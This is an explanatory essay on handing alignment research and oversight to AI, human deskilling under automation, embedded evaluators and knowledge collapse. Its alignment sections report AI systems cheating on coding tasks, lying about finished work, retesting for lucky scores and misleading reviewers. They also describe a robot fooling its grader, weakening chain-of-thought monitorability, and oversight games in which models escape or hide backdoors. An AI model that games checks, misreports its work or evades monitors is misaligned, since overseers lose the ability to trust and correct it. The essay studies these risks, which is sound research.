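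There is some evidence from mathematics that authors use AI reviews to correct their papers. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from papers posted online and searched for counterexamples. The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September 2026. The share with minor errors fell from 30% to 16%. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician who worked on the study, says this is probably because some authors had already checked their papers with AI and fixed the errors it found.

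The drop in major errors is probably not just chance, although the later figure represents only two papers. But Gehrunger notes that recent papers are also more often partly AI-written, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments. Also, if authors checked their drafts with a similar model, they would have removed the errors that such models can find and left the rest. The papers would have improved, but by a smaller proportion than the model's count suggests. To find out how many errors remain, mathematicians would have to check a sample of the recent papers themselves or translate the proofs into a form that a proof checker can verify.

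## Delegating alignment research and oversight to AI: the argument and its premises

Mathematicians who doubt an AI's review can still work through a sample of the papers themselves. People may have no such fallback when the work under review is the design of a more capable AI. Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people want them to do. One widely discussed plan is to hand a growing share of this research to AI, so that each new model helps to align and oversee its successor. (A generation in this plan is a new, more capable model.)

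Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, describe the plan as a chain that starts with Agent 0, a model that people have good reason to trust. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to develop alignment methods for Agent 1 and to estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2. The hope is that the gap between successive agents stays small enough for each one to help align and assess the next.

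This bootstrapping argument has four premises:

1. People cannot supply enough oversight by themselves.
2. Current AI systems are trustworthy enough to start the work.
3. Good safety work is easier to check than to produce.
4. Errors shrink from one generation to the next.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the plan is less demanding than it seems, because the AI researchers only have to match the best human experts. Building them safely should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. So if people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build safe AI researchers first and then use their help. This argument doesn't show that people could build either one safely.

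### Whether people can supply enough oversight

In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo first suggest getting more oversight from people, by having users report an AI's misunderstandings and unrequested actions and having developers train later models on these reports. They don't expect this to be enough in the long run. Experts already struggle to tell a blunder from a brilliant move when an AI plays Go, and the consequences of real-world decisions are much harder to trace.

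An AI can also learn to fool the people who grade it. In one experiment that Tallinn and Ngo describe, a person rewarded a simulated robot for grasping a ball. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. A reward model can reduce the amount of human feedback needed. But in another experiment, after people stopped supplying new judgments, the agents eventually found bad behavior that the reward model scored highly.

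The speed of AI research adds to the problem. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

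Doubling the pace of progress leaves much less time for human review and the fixes that follow. If a developer makes a certain amount of progress in 12 months and a full safety review takes five months, seven months remain to fix the problems it finds. If the same progress takes six months, only one month remains.

Anthropic's safety policy treats such an acceleration as a warning sign. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when overall progress reaches, or is expected to reach, twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. She thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that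 they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The first premise therefore looks sound at the current pace, but developers choose that pace. Carlsmith thinks slowing down is extremely valuable even if automation succeeds. He favors automating alignment research partly because he doubts the world will manage a long pause.

### How debate and recursive oversight work

If people can't judge an AI's work directly, other AIs might help them to judge it. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. The best-known one is debate:

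1. Someone picks a question that the judge can't easily answer and assigns opposing answers to two AI debaters.
2. The debaters take turns. Each can read everything said so far and attack the other's claims.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the transcript and picks a winner.
4. In training, one debater's gain is the other's loss, so both should learn to make arguments that are hard to refute.

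Debate could save the judge a lot of work. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. The critic names the half that contains the error, then the quarter, and so on. After ten choices, the judge has only one step to examine.

AI debate works only if the critic can find the error and the judge can recognize it. Tallinn and Ngo identify these as the method's two bottlenecks. The online essay *Automation collapse* (Irving and colleagues, 2024) raises the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a model can detect that some reasoning is flawed but can't locate the flaw. Two capable debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge.

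Recursive oversight uses AI to help people grade AI over several generations of assistants. People first train an assistant on tasks they can grade themselves. The assistant then splits a harder task into parts, and people grade the parts with its help. The combined grades train a stronger assistant, which helps with still harder tasks. A developer can also have a large team of AIs work for a long time on one evaluation, then train a single model to imitate the team's verdicts with less compute. The grader's training data then comes from earlier graders, as in a training loop, so a mistake in the early verdicts can pass to every later grader.

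Splitting up a task doesn't always make it easy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model is to the real model. Experts can disagree about that even when it is the only question they are asked. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however finely someone divided the task and however many debates the workers heard. Human experts evaluating superhuman research might be in the same position. But early automated researchers would only need to match human experts, which should make their work easier to evaluate.

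### Whether current systems are trustworthy enough

In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. But a model can cut corners without having a hidden long-term goal. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. In another test, GPT-5.5 lied about finishing the task in 29% of samples. Models should cheat less often on ordinary work, but alignment research contains many problems that nobody knows how to solve.

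The clearest evidence on how AI behaves in this role comes from Anthropic's fellowship program. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten kinds of bad behavior. They searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent simply retested the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. (Some cases fell into more than one group.)

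None of the methods the researchers reported was a confirmed cheat. But Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the suspected cases, so the agents and their reviewer could have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

Trust in a working agent depends heavily on being able to tell what it is doing, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls monitorability. Developers commonly have one frontier model read another's actions and chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a large group of researchers recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehavior and that future development choices could make it less useful.

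Part of that warning seems to be coming true. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might degrade. The institute has since tracked the relevant properties in its pre-release tests of frontier models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

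Developers might compensate by examining a model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text. The interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Newer models aren't necessarily less trustworthy than older ones, but a clean monitoring record is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a monitor with less visibility will also report fewer problems. The second premise is therefore easier to defend for tasks with a good outside check on the result. Carlsmith would consider using even a scheming AI for such tasks, but only as a dangerous, temporary measure with strong safeguards against sabotage and escape.

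### Whether safety work is easier to check than to produce

Some kinds of research are harder to check than others. Carlsmith distinguishes work to improve a number, such as a benchmark score, from ordinary science, in which experts interpret experiments and test predictions. Conceptual research is the hardest to check. It includes much of philosophy and long-range forecasting, where people mostly have to think and argue without learning the answer. In alignment, it includes identifying new threats and making the overall case that a system is safe.

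Chen and colleagues' agents worked on the easiest kind. For each behavior, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false beliefs, five agents tried to improve a small open model. An agent would read earlier research, write up a method and train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result without showing the agent any test questions. Each run lasted up to 48 hours. For all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never worked on.

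Twenty-eight experienced researchers also had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The more practical finding may be that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

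Even here, the checks may have missed damage to the model's general abilities. The agents had to preserve these abilities, but the test could detect only large losses. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. With 200 test prompts, drops of that size could be due to chance, so the methods passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test rules out a collapse in ability but can't show that nothing changed.

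*Automation collapse* explains why good test results can't carry the whole argument. It compares three ways to use AI:

| Who designs the safety method | What people check |
|---|---|
| People, with AI filling in details | The design, and why AI's details can't make it unsafe |
| AI | Only the results of experiments on the systems it produces |
| AI | The results and the AI's reasoning about why the method is safe |

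The middle option still requires hard thinking, even though people look only at results, because they need a reason to believe that their experiments would expose an unsafe system. That reason has to be as strong as the safety case for a method people had designed themselves, so in this respect the middle option "collapses" into the first. The last option avoids the collapse but requires people to judge new and possibly very difficult arguments.

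*Automation collapse* doesn't reject automation, which could still make research much faster. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents found the training methods, but the researchers still had to validate the benchmarks, hide the test data and decide what counted as cheating. More scores of the same kind can't settle whether a model that does well on benchmarks will also behave well in the world, so that requires a separate judgment.

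Bowkis and colleagues think automated research could go most badly wrong on this sort of judgment. They call the problem tasks "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If people reward research that looks right to them, training removes only the mistakes they can see. AI may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested.

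Combining sound results can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a new model is scheming. Ten papers each report evidence three times as likely to appear if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, in the model's favor. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, together they may provide no more evidence than a single paper. The odds are then 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance of scheming. Treating the papers as independent would make the combined estimate badly wrong, even though each paper could be correct about its own experiment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing versions of debate and recursive oversight don't handle this problem well.

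In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but a wrong safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices. Carlsmith accepts this difference in stakes but is more hopeful about checking. AI experiments run quickly, and researchers can examine a model's internals far more easily than a biologist can examine a living brain. If AI can automate experimental research, it could run many tests of the oversight methods themselves.

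In one such test, researchers would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, and physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. If debate or another method let the physicists tell right answers from wrong ones, the result would support the third premise for work beyond the checkers' expertise. It would be weaker evidence about conceptual alignment research, where there are no known answers to check against.

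### Whether errors shrink from one generation to the next

Anthropic's fellows also tried a short version of one step in the chain by having Claude Sonnet 5 reduce alignment failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's score on an automated audit of its behavior to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

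This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. But the early version had already received some training on alignment-relevant data, and the two models were close in ability. The audit can't show whether the remaining failures were a kind that Sonnet 5 would also miss in later models. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability if the worst failures appear only during tasks that last days, because each experiment would then take much longer.

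Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how a chain of overseers would perform. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard has a rating of E_G in the game and the Houdini a rating of E_H, the Guard wins with probability

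p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

They then fitted lines relating skill in each game to general ability, and used them to predict how often oversight would succeed if the final Houdini's general ability was 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Predicted success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its role from a group of villagers | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win over a judge | 51.7% |
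| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a simulated AI company | 9.4% |

A judge who picked at random would be right half the time in Debate, so its figure is less impressive than it looks beside the much lower figures for the rest. Each prediction uses the best number of intermediate overseers. Every link has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of its links' probabilities.

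To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a Guard's rating in the game is 300 points higher than that of a Houdini with equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating. The target's general ability is 600 points above the first Guard's.

| Links in the chain | Guard's chance in each link | Chance that every link succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
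| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 64% | 26% |
| 4 | 70% | 24% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier, but each additional step adds another chance to fail. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, the best choice would be a single step, which would have only a 3% chance of success.

The percentages from Engels and colleagues shouldn't be read as forecasts for real systems. The researchers only told the models to act as adversaries, and the models are now old. The predictions also extrapolate from fitted lines. In the actual backdoor games, even the strongest Houdinis did little better than break even against the weakest Guards. The more lasting lesson is that oversight works better on tasks that favor the overseer, especially if that advantage grows with ability.

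The same multiplication applies to any property that developers want to preserve, such as honesty about failed experiments. If each generation preserves it with probability 0.95, the chance that it survives ten generations unbroken is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The chance falls to one half after about 13.5 generations. If the risk instead halves each generation, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance stays above 90% however long the chain is. But if the risk rises by one percentage point each generation because newer models are harder to check, the chance falls to about 37% after ten generations. A low initial error rate therefore can't replace the fourth premise.

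An independent check can change the result because it can restore a property that an earlier generation lost. Let g_n be the probability that generation n has the property, and r the chance that the check finds and repairs a loss by the next generation. Then

g_{n+1} = 0.95 · g_n + r · (1 − g_n)

With r = 0.5, the probability settles at about 0.91 and is still there after a hundred generations. Without repair, it would be below 0.01 by then.

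These calculations assume that the chances stay the same whatever happened earlier, so they leave out the case in which one flaw affects the whole chain. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the assessment method works for every generation and a 5% chance that it fails from the start. The property then survives ten generations with probability 0.95, compared with 0.60 under the earlier assumption. But the last nine approvals add no evidence that the method works, and if it doesn't, applying it again won't fix the problem.

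A loss can also weaken the check. If an agent stops reporting failed experiments honestly and then helps to assess its successor, r may drop just when repair is most needed. At r = 0.05, the chance of having the property after ten generations is about 67%, only slightly better than with no check. Correlated errors between agents that share training data could also lower r, even without dishonesty. Tests that people control, or assessments by outside evaluators, would help to keep r high if they can detect the relevant faults. The equation also assumes that a repair comes in time, but a dangerous model could do irreversible harm before anyone corrects it.

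Developers could start measuring r while mistakes still do little harm. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The share of errors the second team finds would be a rough estimate of r for those kinds of errors.

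## Human skill and institutional authority under delegated oversight

The exercise proposed by Bowkis and colleagues, in which one team hides errors and another looks for them, measures whether people can notice a fault, but noticing it helps only if someone can then stop the system, correct its work or get the work done another way. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) treat this as the difference between oversight and control. Control aims to prevent failures before or during a system's operation. Oversight reviews what a system has already done, or sets policy for it, and mostly serves to detect failures, repair the damage and discourage future ones.

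A limit built into a fuel pump's controller is control even though nobody watches it, while an auditor who reads last month's logs has oversight but no control. Manheim and Homewood argue that preventive oversight depends on control, because an alarm can prevent a failure only if the person it alerts can intervene. They also warn about approval steps in which a person signs off a decision that the software has in effect already made, which add no control even though they look like it on an organization chart.

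*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, lists what people need in order to oversee an AI agent. To intervene in time, they have to know what the agent can and can't do and see what it is doing, so that they can tell when to pause it. They also have to be able to limit its tools and data.

An institution can keep the right to intervene but lose the practical ability to do so. Its staff may lose their skills, its reviewers may approve everything by default, or it may no longer have the people and tools to do the work without AI.

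### Why automation leaves people with the hardest tasks

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described these problems in factories and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but they have had less practice. Operators of manual plants would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who suddenly has to take over an automated plant doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also feared that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned from manual work, and that the next generation would never acquire them.

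Watching is hard too. Even a motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge writes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" when a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more information, because the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them.

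A more reliable system can make the reviewer's job harder. A reviewer who checks 50 outputs a day will see two or three errors daily if one in 20 is wrong. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer will see an error about once every 20 working days, which gives them little practice and little reason to stay alert.

Later aviation research supports some of this. An overseer most needs to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that pilots get worse at all three under automation, though their manual skills survive largely intact.

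### What happened to endoscopists

The best-known medical evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, and the drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed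 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

However, this was a before-and-after comparison without randomization, and the centers had become much busier. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening program and they could take more patients from the waiting list. If the doctors hurried, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Detection in the examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that gap could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain both declines. The two centers with the highest starting rates had the largest drops, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck. The researchers later described their work as hypothesis-generating.

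Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
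| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a drop to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the drop in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on a tool that didn't raise their detection rate.

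*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a Japanese center that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, but doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a small loss. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The case that AI erodes experienced doctors' skills therefore rests on one result with several other possible explanations.

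### Skills that people never build

There is better evidence that AI help can keep people from practicing. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen participants a chatbot for solving fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the larger of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, while those who had worked alone solved 77%.

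The loss was concentrated among people who had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison doesn't show that asking for answers caused the difference. Pay also didn't depend on getting answers right, so some participants may have lost interest when their help disappeared. Because the session took about 15 minutes, the experiment provides little evidence about how years of use would affect a professional.

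Studies of work closer to oversight suggest the same. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment with 52 novice programmers in which those with AI access ended up weaker at reading and debugging code, skills that reviewers of AI-written code need. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes research in which people judged claims more accurately with AI but didn't improve without it. Over several weeks, they got worse at judging new claims just after using the AI.

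In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's later ability depended more on how much reasoning they still did themselves than on how often they asked for help. Assistants that withhold direct answers can prevent skill loss, according to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), but earlier studies had not shown that people learn more with them than without AI.

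### Approval by default

A reviewer can have the necessary skills and still not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, and it can begin as soon as people trust the system. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies in which the error rate was around 55% even though pilots could have caught the fault from information in front of them.

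The effect of cursory review on an institution is easy to underestimate because the records still show that a person approved every item. If reviewers catch 90% of errors in the items they check properly, but check only one item in five properly, they catch 18% of all errors.

Checking only the final answer can also let mistakes through. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on routine analysis. One agent had to average the speed of each fruit fly in a group, then average across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

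Reviewing the steps takes time, however. Passi and Singh cite another test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question about presidents' birthplaces. A user who has to read that much to check a one-line answer may be tempted to approve it without reading the messages.

The fieldwork shows that such failures happen, but a few cases from one laboratory can't show how often. Passi and Singh also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. This claim fits Bainbridge's account, but they did not measure this in their fieldwork.

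*The oversight paradox* has less evidence for its main claim that people's ability to oversee AI declines as AI takes over more of their work. Its figures on pilots concern automation bias rather than loss of skill. Its benchmark scores show that models have improved quickly, which doesn't establish that reviewers have become worse. Its example of a lawyer who loses the feel for contracts after two years of reviewing AI drafts is hypothetical. It also asserts that in many cases the human overseer could no longer do the job without AI, but gives no count.

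### When nobody can do the work without AI

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each settle three claims an hour in a 35-hour week, or 10,500 claims a week. It hands the work to AI and keeps ten of them as reviewers. If they find a serious fault and switch the system off, each week they can settle 1,050 claims by hand and the backlog grows by more than 9,000. The managers still have the authority to stop the system, but they would face heavy pressure to leave it running. If nobody rebuilds the staff, the loss of control could become permanent.

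Bainbridge noted that shutting down is a good response to a fault only when it is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, and hospitals and payment systems are in a similar position, so controlling them includes having another way to keep them running. Bainbridge mentions a suggestion that plants wire their main displays directly to the instruments, so that operators could still read them if the computer failed. An office might keep a second supplier or a manual procedure that staff have already tried.

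Passi and Singh recommend that organizations name in advance the people who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or order it to redo the work. They also advise buyers to secure access to the relevant logs before adopting a system, because after an incident they might otherwise depend on the vendor's goodwill to see them. These recommendations are sensible, but Passi and Singh did not compare organizations that follow them with organizations that don't.

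### Whether people oversee better with AI

A decline in unaided skill might be acceptable if people with AI catch more faults than people alone. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in a letter that responds to the Polish study and has the same title. When a tool reliably handles part of a task, they write, doctors practice that part less and pay more attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.

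There is good evidence that AI helps doctors detect adenomas. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system also found a benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have become worse at detection from using AI. Zhou considers this hard to support without examining how each trial chose its doctors.

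If detection rises by 8 percentage points when AI is on and falls by 6 points when it is off, overall detection improves as long as doctors use AI in more than 43% of examinations. This estimate is rough because it takes the Polish decline at face value and combines results from very different groups of patients.

Average performance is an incomplete test of oversight, because an overseer matters most when the AI is wrong. If a tool misses a growth and the doctor has learned to look only where the tool points, the doctor will miss it too. An AI assistant is therefore most useful to a reviewer when its mistakes differ from those of the system under review and the reviewer still looks independently. The online essay *Keep humans in the loop* describes a training scheme that depends on a person and a model doing better together than either does alone. This is plausible for many tasks, but the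 essay offers no data. A fair test would compare reviewers with and without AI help and include cases where the AI assistant gives bad advice.

### Legal duties and practice without AI

The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system, a category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit decisions, must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

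These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The EU's data protection law already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. According to *The oversight paradox*, regulators do not accept token human review as a way around that restriction.

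A law can more easily give a reviewer a stop button than ensure that the reviewer knows when to use it. Practice without AI directly addresses the need for that skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators if that is impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with AI switched off and to track performance separately with and without it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* includes requirements for maintaining competence, though these are based on formal expert consensus.

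If AI raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points, as it did in the trials, switching it off for practice in one examination in ten would mean finding adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. Practising on simulators avoids those missed adenomas, but nobody can simulate faults that nobody has anticipated, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

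Tracking unaided performance also takes a lot of data. A hospital would need about 820 examinations without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. That is feasible for a large center but not for most individual doctors.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers could lose the ability to judge their own models in the same ways, and they also have a commercial interest in approving them. One remedy is to place outside evaluators within the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. METR can publish its reports without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

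OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements should make it harder for a company to approve its own work by default. But METR now assesses both companies, so anything its methods miss could be missed at both. Redactions can also remove the information readers most need, as they did in METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

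Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The two have similar access, but bank examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only investigate, advise and publish. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the evaluators provide oversight, and control stays with the company unless a government steps in. The timing of reports therefore matters, because if an evaluator agrees to delay a critical one until after a model's release, the public will learn of the problem too late to object to the release.

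## Knowledge collapse: narrowing in what people read, write and believe

Reviewers and evaluators depend on what they read, and AI supplies a growing share of it. Someone who asks a chatbot for the main risks of a new system will probably get the ones people write about most. If everyone who might have thought of a rarer risk also asks a chatbot, a society can forget that risk even though a library still has a description of it.

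*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, along with a narrowing of what they think is worth looking for. The second narrowing matters because information that nobody looks for has no influence, even if it is still available.

Keisha and colleagues used "knowledge collapse" for a language model that keeps writing fluently while it loses facts, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also applies the term to models. Peterson's effect is about people. It could happen with a model that never changes, and it doesn't require AI-written text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article unaided. An AI detector would not flag the article, although the list came from the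 model. Writers who all rely on Google's top results can have a similar effect, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

### Peterson's model

Peterson simulates a community that is trying to learn the shape of a distribution, which stands for everything there is to know:

1. The truth is a bell-shaped curve with fairly thick tails. Common knowledge lies near the center and rare knowledge in the tails.
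2. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn something and how. Traditional research gives a random draw from the whole curve at full price. AI gives a cheaper draw, but only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the center.
3. The 100 most recent draws, smoothed into a curve, make up public knowledge. AI draws count as much as the others.
4. People earn more the further their draw moves public knowledge towards the truth.
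5. Everyone sees what each source has recently earned and updates their estimate of its value.
6. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives. It takes current public knowledge as the full range of what there is to know and searches only within that range.

The AI's range covers a little under 60% of the truth, so AI never supplies anything from the rest. But people have a reason to resist the narrowing, because a draw from a neglected tail earns more. How soon they notice depends on the learning rate η. If v is the estimated value of a source and I is what it earned in the last round, then

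v_{t+1} = v_t + η · (I_t − v_t)

(The paper prints the difference in brackets the other way round, which would move estimates away from the evidence and is presumably a misprint.)

The Hellinger distance measures how far public knowledge is from the truth. It is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI was not discounted, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half price. If everyone always used AI and its range stayed fixed, the distance would be about 0.5. Peterson describes the half-price result as 3.2 times further from the truth than the result without a discount, but the printed distances give about 4.4 times.

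The effect is minimal if the AI's range extends to two standard deviations. Faster learning also reduces it and can make up for a larger discount. Without new generations, public knowledge loses whatever lies outside the AI's range but doesn't keep narrowing. The progressive collapse therefore depends on people mistaking what is currently known for everything there is. Peterson suggests that AI systems could have the same effect as new generations if they summarize one another's summaries.

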